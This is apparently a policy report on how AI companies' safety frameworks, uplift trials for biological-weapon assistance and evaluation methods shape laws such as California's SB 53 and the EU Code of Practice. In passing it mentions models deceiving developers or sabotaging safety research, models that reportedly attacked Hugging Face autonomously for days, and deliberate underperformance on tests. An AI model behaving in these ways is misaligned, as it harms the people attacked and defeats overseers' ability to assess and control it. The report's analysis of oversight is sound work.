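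In November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had said in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, so dropping the earlier language had not ruled this out.

### System cards as legal documents

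A system card can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires, as the law firm ZwillGen confirms, so what a company writes in a card can have legal consequences. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The first public dispute under the law involved the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. In the card, OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable and applied the label as a precaution.

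At this level, the Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the system card explained the intended meaning. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards applied only to a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

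OpenAI thus used one unreviewed document, the card released with the model, to interpret another, its safety framework. If the card's explanation only clarified the framework, OpenAI may have complied with it all along, but if it materially changed the framework, the company would have needed to publish a revised version with a justification. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the original wording ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

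The argument came up again in July, after the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan that those models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR's comparison covers the 12 companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. All 12 describe safeguards for deployed models and a process for updating the framework. Nine set capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven say they intend to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. These counts show only which topics the companies cover, so a company with a vague threshold counts the same as one with a demanding threshold.

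Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much companies commit to by scoring the same number of frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in the industry on every criterion.

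| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies could improve their governance a lot by copying rivals, but they would find much less to copy on thresholds. This is a serious weakness for SB 53, which relies on companies to set good thresholds.

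Most of the companies also qualify important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for improving risk management internally than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

The researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and they gave credit for the presence of a commitment more than for its quality. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore can't be used to compare its safety with an airline's. Some of the scoring is subjective, though the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores. Siméon Campos co-wrote both the study and the model its criteria follow, so the benchmark is not independent of the people applying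 it. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's legal framework, so its ranking may no longer hold.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

Anthropic's early mistakes are a good argument for delegation. Its 2023 policy treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Thirteen months later, the company decided that this level of ability did not call for those safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It also dropped its three-month testing schedule because teams were rushing evaluations instead of improving them. If a legislature had put the 2023 policy into law, every developer might still be following rules that Anthropic had abandoned.

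Companies can also update their policies more often than most legislatures could amend a statute. Anthropic, for example, has published five versions of its policy in 2026 alone. Developers know more than officials about their unreleased models, and under SB 53 they can try out different thresholds in public before anyone writes a single standard into law.

The first objection to using company thresholds is the conflict of interest, since a company can set a high threshold to avoid the product delays or expensive safeguards it may have to accept under a low one. The law also requires less of companies that promise less. Johnston described SB 53's floor as low because a company only has to adopt a plan of its own choosing, describe it honestly and not violate it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the act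 for providing "disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

Competition could make this worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others have grounds to do the same. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. That is a benefit, but a company can still abandon them openly, and people who object can do little to stop it.

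The arguments for delegation are strongest for the level of each threshold, which depends on technical knowledge that changes quickly, and much weaker for the threshold's form and the timing of changes. A legislature doesn't need AI expertise to require that thresholds be measurable, as the EU Code does, or that a company publish a change before relying on it. Anthropic already promises to publish new versions of its voluntary policy by the day they take effect, so California could apply the same rule to the framework that the law requires from every large developer, without setting any thresholds itself.

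## "Uplift" and the measurement of help with biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, so the company needs a way to measure help. The usual measure is uplift: how much better people do a task with a model than with a baseline such as internet search. Testers set two groups the same task, give the model to only one of them and compare the results. They report uplift as a difference or a ratio:

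difference = M − B

ratio = M ÷ B

M is the average score or success rate of the group with the model, and B is that of the baseline group.

If a model raises the success rate from 1 percent to 3 percent, the ratio is 3 but the difference is only 2 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 80 percent gives a smaller ratio, 2, although the difference is 40 points. The baseline also limits the ratio. If the baseline group scores 25 percent, a perfect score for the other group gives a ratio of only 4.

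### What small groups can show

Suppose Halden, the invented company, asks 16 people to plan a harmless laboratory project and gives eight of them its model. Those eight average 50 points out of 100 and the others average 25, so the uplift is 25 points, or 2×. Scores vary widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error, which indicates how far chance alone might move the difference, is:

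√(20²/8 + 20²/8) = 10 points

For groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 4 to 46 points. The interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 5.2, so Halden's model might barely raise scores or might multiply them by five. With 80 people in each group and the same averages, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 1.7 and 2.5.

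### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, which made four groups of 25. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

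On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", because none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, the level it had chosen as concerning, and again found no significant difference.

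The first result depends on a statistical adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. Researchers who run many tests will probably get a few "significant" results by luck, so the correction divides the usual 5 percent cut-off by the number of tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two cohorts. If it counted all 50 combinations, the cut-off was 0.1 percent. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

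The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was wrong because the study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024) reports that this was the core objection to the study. It's a good objection, since missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI made much the same point about these harms when it discussed the limits of significance tests.

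Marcus also called the 8-out-of-10 level arbitrary, and OpenAI admitted that nobody yet knew how much access to information would be dangerous. But Marcus read too much into some small numbers. On one task, four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about 17 percent of the time.

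OpenAI gave the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The biologists' larger gain therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than novices. Neither version could browse the web. Walsh adds that the study tested access to information, not the ability to make anything.

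### Anthropic's trial of Claude 4

For its May 2025 system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The internet group averaged 25 percent, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Claude Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

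Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. It attributed these limits to its own threat analysis but did not include the calculation in its account of the trial. If the 5× limit refers to the same ratio of average scores, no model could have reached it. The internet group averaged 25 percent, so even an average of 100 percent in the group using the model would have given a ratio of 4.

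Opus 4 scored below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out dangerous capability and released the model with stricter safeguards. The statistics support that caution. Anthropic gives both the internet and the Opus 4 averages as plus or minus 13 points. If those figures are standard deviations and each group had eight people, the 95 percent interval for uplift runs from about 1.7 to 4.2 for Opus 4 and from 1.1 to 2.9 for Sonnet 4. The trial alone therefore could not quite show that even Sonnet 4 was below the 2.8 limit. Anthropic also relied on other tests, including interviews in which biosecurity specialists questioned the models.

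*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes samples of 8 to 10 people as "extremely small". Few companies were publishing trials of any size. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it compared, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also applied different burdens of proof. In 2024 OpenAI looked for significant evidence of danger and reported finding none, whereas in 2025 Anthropic looked for enough evidence of safety. Anthropic's approach spread quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI also became more cautious, and in *Preparing for future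 AI capabilities in biology* it rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

Under the newer approach, a small trial gives a company little reassurance, because its wide interval makes danger harder to rule out. Companies therefore have a reason to run larger trials, provided they look at the whole interval and not just the average.

### Larger trials and a real laboratory

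*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hands-on work. Their organisation, Active Site, gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks. The novices worked alone on five tasks that represent the skills needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to also use leading models without their usual safety filters.

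Of the people with models, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, respectively. Because so few people finished, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

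The people with models did get further. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. A statistical model fitted after the trial to pooled data from all five tasks estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.4×, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a modest one remains quite plausible. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

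The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before participants began.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, studied 57 novices who answered difficult biology questions or completed coding tasks on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy rate was only about 3.4 times as high. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet. The models often did better still on their own.

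The largest trial, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with limited training, 139 of them for biology (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some wrote attack plans with an unreleased model, some used the internet alone, and some wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

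Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least a tenth of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. The researchers found no material uplift in biology but did find it for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before release. Setting the rules in advance is good practice, but requiring every condition to hold makes uplift harder to find, and Amazon chose the conditions for its own model.

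Gupta and colleagues also write that OpenAI's earlier evaluation had no control group or randomisation, although their appendix lists it as a randomised trial.

### Why written and hands-on tests can disagree

A written plan omits much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Someone can describe a procedure correctly but still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells are dying. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work.

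Models can also improve a plan without teaching the person anything, because they produce long, detailed text that participants can copy. OpenAI suspected that this accounted for some of the gain in completeness scores, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that many answers contained text written by a model. In a laboratory, novices have to act on the text, and they may not notice when it is wrong. Hong and colleagues report that models often suggested incorrect materials for one of the harder tasks.

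Participants may also use the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, although all had taken a four-hour training course. A determined attacker might practise for longer, so the trial could understate the danger.

Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people rarely write down, may also matter less than many experts assume. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures. The pilot found no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Uplift is hard to measure when nearly everyone can do a task, because a model has little room to help, or when nearly everyone fails, because modest help is hard to detect.

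The written and laboratory results may not conflict, since Anthropic's 2.53× lies just inside both of Hong and colleagues' intervals. But one trial scored plans and the other counted completed work, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift figures across such different kinds of study. It recommends reporting uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise.

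Companies still use written trials for newer models. According to a summary by hugobowne in *RSP Evaluations*, participants using Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. That suggests better plans, but it is weak evidence of whether the participants could carry them out.

### From trials to rules

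Governments and companies began referring to help for novices at about the same time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued three months before OpenAI published its trial, covered models that could substantially lower the barrier to biological weapons for non-experts. Specialists outside the companies were also running similar studies. According to Gupta and colleagues, the research organisation RAND compared teams with and without models in 2023 and found no significant difference.

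| Concept in a rule or guidance | Closest company source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert-level assistance" with weapons (SB 53) | Amazon's safety framework of February 2025, on expert-level instruction for non-experts | Similar only |
| Lower barriers for people seeking chemical or biological weapons (EU Code of Practice) | Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, though the executive order is at least as close | Similar only |
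| Added risk compared with existing tools (draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, 2025) | OpenAI's 2024 study and Anthropic's 2023 policy | Similar only |
| Human uplift tests against tools such as internet search (UK AI Safety Institute, February 2024) | OpenAI's study, published days earlier | Similar only |

The EU Code also lists human uplift studies among the methods companies can use to test models. By 2025, the word "uplift" was too common among testers to be distinctive. "Expert-level" isn't distinctive either. Gupta and colleagues point to the phrase "expert-level performance" in the NIST draft, where it describes a benchmark result.

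SB 53 does not define "expert-level assistance", so the phrase has at least three plausible meanings. It could mean that the model's answers are as good as an expert's, that a novice with the model performs as well as an expert, or that the model helps a novice as much as a human expert would.

Benchmarks measure the quality of answers, though most public multiple-choice tests of this kind have quickly become too easy for models, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Zhang and colleagues compared experts with novices who used models. But none of the trials above included novices advised by a human expert, so none measured the third meaning, which is probably the most natural reading of "assistance".

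Suppose Halden runs a trial that does include such a group, and gets these average scores out of 100:

| Who did the task | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet alone | 10 |
| Novices with Halden's model | 30 |
| Novices with a human expert to advise them | 50 |
| Experts, with or without the model | 70 |

The model triples the novices' score but doesn't improve the experts'. Most people would call that dangerous uplift if the task were part of making a weapon. OpenAI's "High" level for biology would probably cover it, because that level concerns meaningful help to novices, as NTI's *Risky Business* explains. Yet the novices with the model still score well below the experts, and the model helps them less than a human adviser would. Halden could argue that the model provides no "expert-level assistance" and so falls outside that part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

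The phrase can also describe a model that gives no measurable uplift. In Amazon's biology trial, specialists rated 19 percent of the plans written with the model as expert-level or better, but the researchers found no material uplift. They didn't report how many plans written using only the internet would have earned the same rating, so the 19 percent doesn't show what the model added.

SB 53 requires no uplift trial, and large developers set their own thresholds, so a developer can choose whichever meaning of "expert-level assistance" suits its evidence. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue that a confident claim about biological risk needs both a sound account of how a model could increase the risk and a robust way to test it. Legislators could make testing easier by replacing the phrase with a comparison, such as whether a model materially raises a non-expert's chance of success over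 what non-AI tools allow.

### Marginal risk and public information

SB 53 already makes a comparison of this kind, but only in its exclusion for information that is public in "a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the late changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The exclusion probably stems from the principle of marginal risk, which the working group behind Newsom's expert report recommended. Under this principle, officials should judge a model by how much danger it adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

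Companies had stated the idea before the working group did. Anthropic's 2023 policy compared models with "non-AI baselines", and OpenAI made improvement over existing resources a design principle of its GPT-4 study. The link between those documents and the exclusion is therefore "similar only".

The principle is sensible, because without it a law could treat a model as dangerous for repeating a textbook. But an uplift trial compares what people can do, while the exclusion compares pieces of information, so the two can lead to different conclusions. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions for dangerous work were already easy to find online. Anthropic replies, in effect, that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material and that a website can't help when something goes wrong. A model could produce large uplift just by choosing the right public sources and answering follow-up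 questions.

Whether the exclusion covers such a model depends on the words "substantially similar form". The exclusion clearly applies if the model recites a published protocol. If the model combines 20 web pages into advice on a user's particular mistake, the better reading is that the exclusion does not apply, because no public source contains that answer in a similar form. A company could still argue that every fact in the answer was public.

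The words "other than a foundation model" also matter because they stop a developer from excusing dangerous output on the grounds that a rival's model already provides it. Some companies do compare their models with rivals' models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares how much the company's own model and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, helped novices write a plan. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing the two models is a reasonable way to assess what one more release adds, but it can't show how much more either model helps than the internet alone.

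If every developer measured uplift against the latest rival model, risk could grow without any release appearing to add much. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10 percent of the time with the internet alone, and each new model multiplies the previous model's rate by 1.3. After five releases the rate is 10 × 1.3⁵, or about 37 percent. Novices would be succeeding nearly four times as often as with the internet alone, but no developer would have reported uplift above 1.3×. Anthropic's Claude 4 card avoids this problem by measuring success against the tools available in 2023.

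A fixed baseline is also hard to use, because testers have to recreate an internet without AI. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, but four people in their internet group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. They therefore advise officials to draw on many kinds of evidence, including simulations and the history of other technologies, rather than wait for trials to settle the question.

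## "State of the art" and "industry best practice"

Lawmakers who write a specific test into a statute may be stuck with it after researchers find a better one. They can instead require companies to follow current good practice without specifying the methods, so the law can cover later methods without another vote. Such a clause names no company document, but if companies developed most of the current methods, it still brings those methods into the law.

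### What the phrases require

Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule and an open one a standard. The LessWrong post *Can we rely on law* gives an example of a rule from missile export controls, whose strictest category covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. An engineer can easily check whether a missile falls in this category, but can also avoid it by designing a missile with a range of 299 kilometres. A duty to take "reasonable care" is a standard. It is harder to evade, but it is also harder to predict how it will be applied, and it moves authority from the lawmaker to the judge who later decides what it meant.

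AI companies usually get to interpret such words first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order often use terms such as "robust" and "standardized" without specifying what they mean in practice. Until a regulator or court defines these terms, each company has to decide for itself whether it complies.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or identify whose consensus counts. It comes closest to explaining the phrase in its findings, where legislators call the publication of safety frameworks "an industry best practice".

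The duty is weaker than it looks, because Halden, the invented company, could comply by writing in its framework that its safety team reads the industry's latest recommendations once a year and adopts those it finds useful. The law makes developers follow their own frameworks, so Halden would have to do the reading, but it would not have to adopt anything. The clause therefore gets the grade "delegated".

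The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act leaves that phrase undefined, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a glossary:

| Term | Meaning in the Code |
|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best available at the time |
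| State of the art | The leading edge of research, governance and technology, ahead of best practice |
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative |

"Best practice" thus depends on what a small number of companies accept. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. "State of the art" is more demanding, and a university or government laboratory can advance it without any company's agreement. The Code calls for at least state-of-the-art evaluations and risk modelling. For many other duties it calls only for "appropriate" measures, though according to its preamble these will often have to be state of the art too.

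German law has long used a similar hierarchy of standards. In its 1978 Kalkar decision, about a nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that when a law refers to generally accepted rules of technology, officials need only find out what most practitioners do. When it refers to the state of the art, they have to examine the latest technical developments and engage with disputes between experts. The higher standard is harder for companies to control, but it will only work if the AI Office has staff with enough expertise to take part in those disputes.

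### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed building company policy and regulation around these tests. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The paper is a preprint with no journal or conference listed.

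The researchers did not invent the tests. They describe earlier ones that ARC Evals, now METR, had run on GPT-4 and Claude, and a DeepMind game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Their contribution was to set out what to test for and how the results should affect training, release and security. Their list of dangerous capabilities closely resembles the one in the Code:

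| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Weapons acquisition | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and other "weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" |
| Deception; persuasion and manipulation | Capabilities to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" |
| Long-horizon planning | "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" |
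| AI development | Automating AI research and development |
| Situational awareness | "Self-reasoning", including knowing when someone is evaluating the model |
| Self-proliferation | Self-replication |
| Political strategy | No direct match |

Eight of the paper's nine categories reappear in some form. Two of its authors, Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, also helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, Bengio as chair of a working group. This is enough to call the link "shared wording", but many other papers used the same terms by 2025, so the drafters may have taken them from elsewhere.

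Shevlane and colleagues also recommended mandatory external audits, and suggested that a risky training run might one day need approval from an auditor or regulator. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. The researchers also warned that evaluations would miss some dangers, that people might trust them too much, and that developers might train models to pass them, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

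### Elicitation, red teaming and safety margins

A low score on a dangerous-capability test may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. Elicitation is the effort they make to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, extra training, software tools or more time to reason. Suppose Halden's model completes a hacking task in 20 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt would report a fairly weak model, but an attacker who tries ten times has about an 89 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the attempts are independent.

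Some elicitation techniques come from reviewed research. In 2022 Google researchers showed that models solve many more problems when a prompt leads them to reason in steps. In a related paper that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The NeurIPS conference accepted both papers. The researchers were trying to improve models' answers and did not study how much elicitation a safety test needs. METR published guidelines on that question on its own website in 2024.

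The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, match what the relevant attackers could do, and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. A company can't meet the attacker requirement by showing that its rivals put in no more effort, so that requirement is a good example of an open standard that doesn't depend on industry custom.

In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a system fail. Armed forces and computer security firms did this long before AI companies. Facebook researchers had people attack a filter for offensive language in 2019, and a DeepMind team used one language model to attack another in 2022. Both studies passed conference review, but Anthropic published its study of nearly 39,000 attacks as a preprint. Leading companies promised red teaming in voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Biden called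 for federal guidelines on it in an executive order three months later.

HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* claims that the Code reflects many of the company's recommendations, which included red teaming and rewards for people who report flaws. HackerOne sells such services. Both measures appear in the Code, but they were already so common that the drafters might have included them without HackerOne's comments.

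A safety margin is the gap between the point at which a company acts and the point at which it expects serious danger. Engineers have used margins for centuries, and Anthropic's 2023 policy, which nobody had peer reviewed, was an early use of the idea for AI models. The company planned to test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and to set its warning signs at a sixth of the dangerous level.

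If the warning sign appears at one sixth of the dangerous level and effective compute grows at most fourfold between tests, a model that just missed the sign at one test would reach at most 67 percent of that level (4 × 1/6) by the next. If the sign appears at one third of the level, the model could reach 133 percent before it is tested again. This calculation assumes that danger depends on effective compute and that no one finds a much better way to elicit the model's abilities between tests.

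The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Signatories must allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that people get around, and model improvements after the assessment.

| Method | What the Code requires | Other official texts | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | At least state-of-the-art tests | AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation | Shared wording, for the list of capabilities |
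| Elicitation | At least the state of the art, and enough to match relevant attackers | Not a separate duty in the AI Act or SB 53 | Similar only |
| Red teaming | One of several test methods a signatory can choose; also a check on network security | AI Act requires adversarial testing; NIST's 2025 draft guidance recommends red teams | Similar only |
| Safety margins | A margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable | The NIST draft recommends one | Similar only |

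Formal technical standards have added little so far. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI, describes how an organisation should run its risk processes but contains no test for dangerous capabilities.

### Who writes the consensus

In the United States, the Frontier Model Forum comes closest to writing down an industry consensus. It published a paper on red teaming in 2023 and has since issued reports on capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. It publishes these itself, without peer review. SB 53 doesn't mention the Forum, but a company that had to show a court what "industry-consensus best practices" were would probably start with the Forum's reports. Since the Forum represents the companies, its reports may well leave out methods that would cost its members a lot.

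Standards committees are more formal, with successive drafts, public comment and votes by national bodies. The AI Act lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard (one the EU recognises as a way to show compliance) replaces it, so committee members may end up choosing the test methods. Moving the work to a committee would not necessarily reduce industry's influence, because large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, while universities and charities often can't.

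The Code is a hard case because independent experts led the drafting but chose among methods that companies had largely developed. The experts were free to reject what companies offered, and companies have good reason to object to some of their demands. For example, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. But few people outside the companies had enough access to advanced models to develop rival methods. The experts' independence probably affected how strict the requirements are more than where the methods came from.

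Under the Code, someone can also qualify to evaluate models by having developed a published method that is "peer-reviewed or widely used". If companies are the main users of a method, their adoption of it can therefore count for as much as peer review.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape expectations for AI developers worldwide. It could do so in California through SB 53, because most of the leading US developers have signed the Code and its methods are arguably already an "industry-consensus best practice". A method could then pass from a company's preprint into the Code and on to California without any state official choosing it.

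### The 2026 proposals to Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as evidence of "a meaningful consensus". OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the requirements these laws share and override state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

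In a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that OpenAI's proposal specifies the override of state laws "far more fully" than the measurement methods and threshold definitions. The review has the same title as the proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The proposal does not define "severe risk", for example, although several duties depend on it. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems that improve themselves. Khan warns that Congress could remove the state laws years before the federal tests are ready.

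The contrast is somewhat overstated. OpenAI covers the override in a few sentences, and Khan's markup includes a call for a more precise account of which state laws it would affect. OpenAI also wants the override to come only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean when Congress passes the law or when CAISI can run the tests. Khan's worry about timing is therefore sound, because Congress can override state laws with one vote, while reliable tests take longer to create.

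Under the proposal, CAISI would develop measurements of self-improvement with AI companies, academics, security agencies and foreign partners. CAISI would be the formal author, but Khan thinks companies would still shape the content, and writes that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". Khan accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise. To limit their influence, the review suggests publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them and giving the public body the final say. Zvi was more favorable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, where he thought the proposal far exceeded expectations but noted that much would depend on the details.

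Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's framework would require independent evaluators to publish reviews of each developer's risk report, and it sets out several ways for a government to block dangerous models. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

In this case the law also influenced the company, because Anthropic took its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. Its proposal went further than the statute on stolen model weights by requiring developers to report any theft, even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic didn't specify the tests either. Developers would describe the standards and evaluations they had used, and outside evaluators would judge the resulting risk assessments.

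### Safety methods as arguments against regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, argues that companies use safety techniques to steer governments towards voluntary rules. It builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid existing law and efforts to change the law, and puts AI evaluations in the second group. According to the paper, companies present evaluations as rigorous enough for voluntary commitments but too immature for binding rules. They then call for more research, which makes both the evaluations and the voluntary commitments that rely on them look more credible.

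Yew and Judge quote a letter about SB 1047 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also note that AI companies fund some of the outside research, partly through the AI Safety Fund, which Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for.

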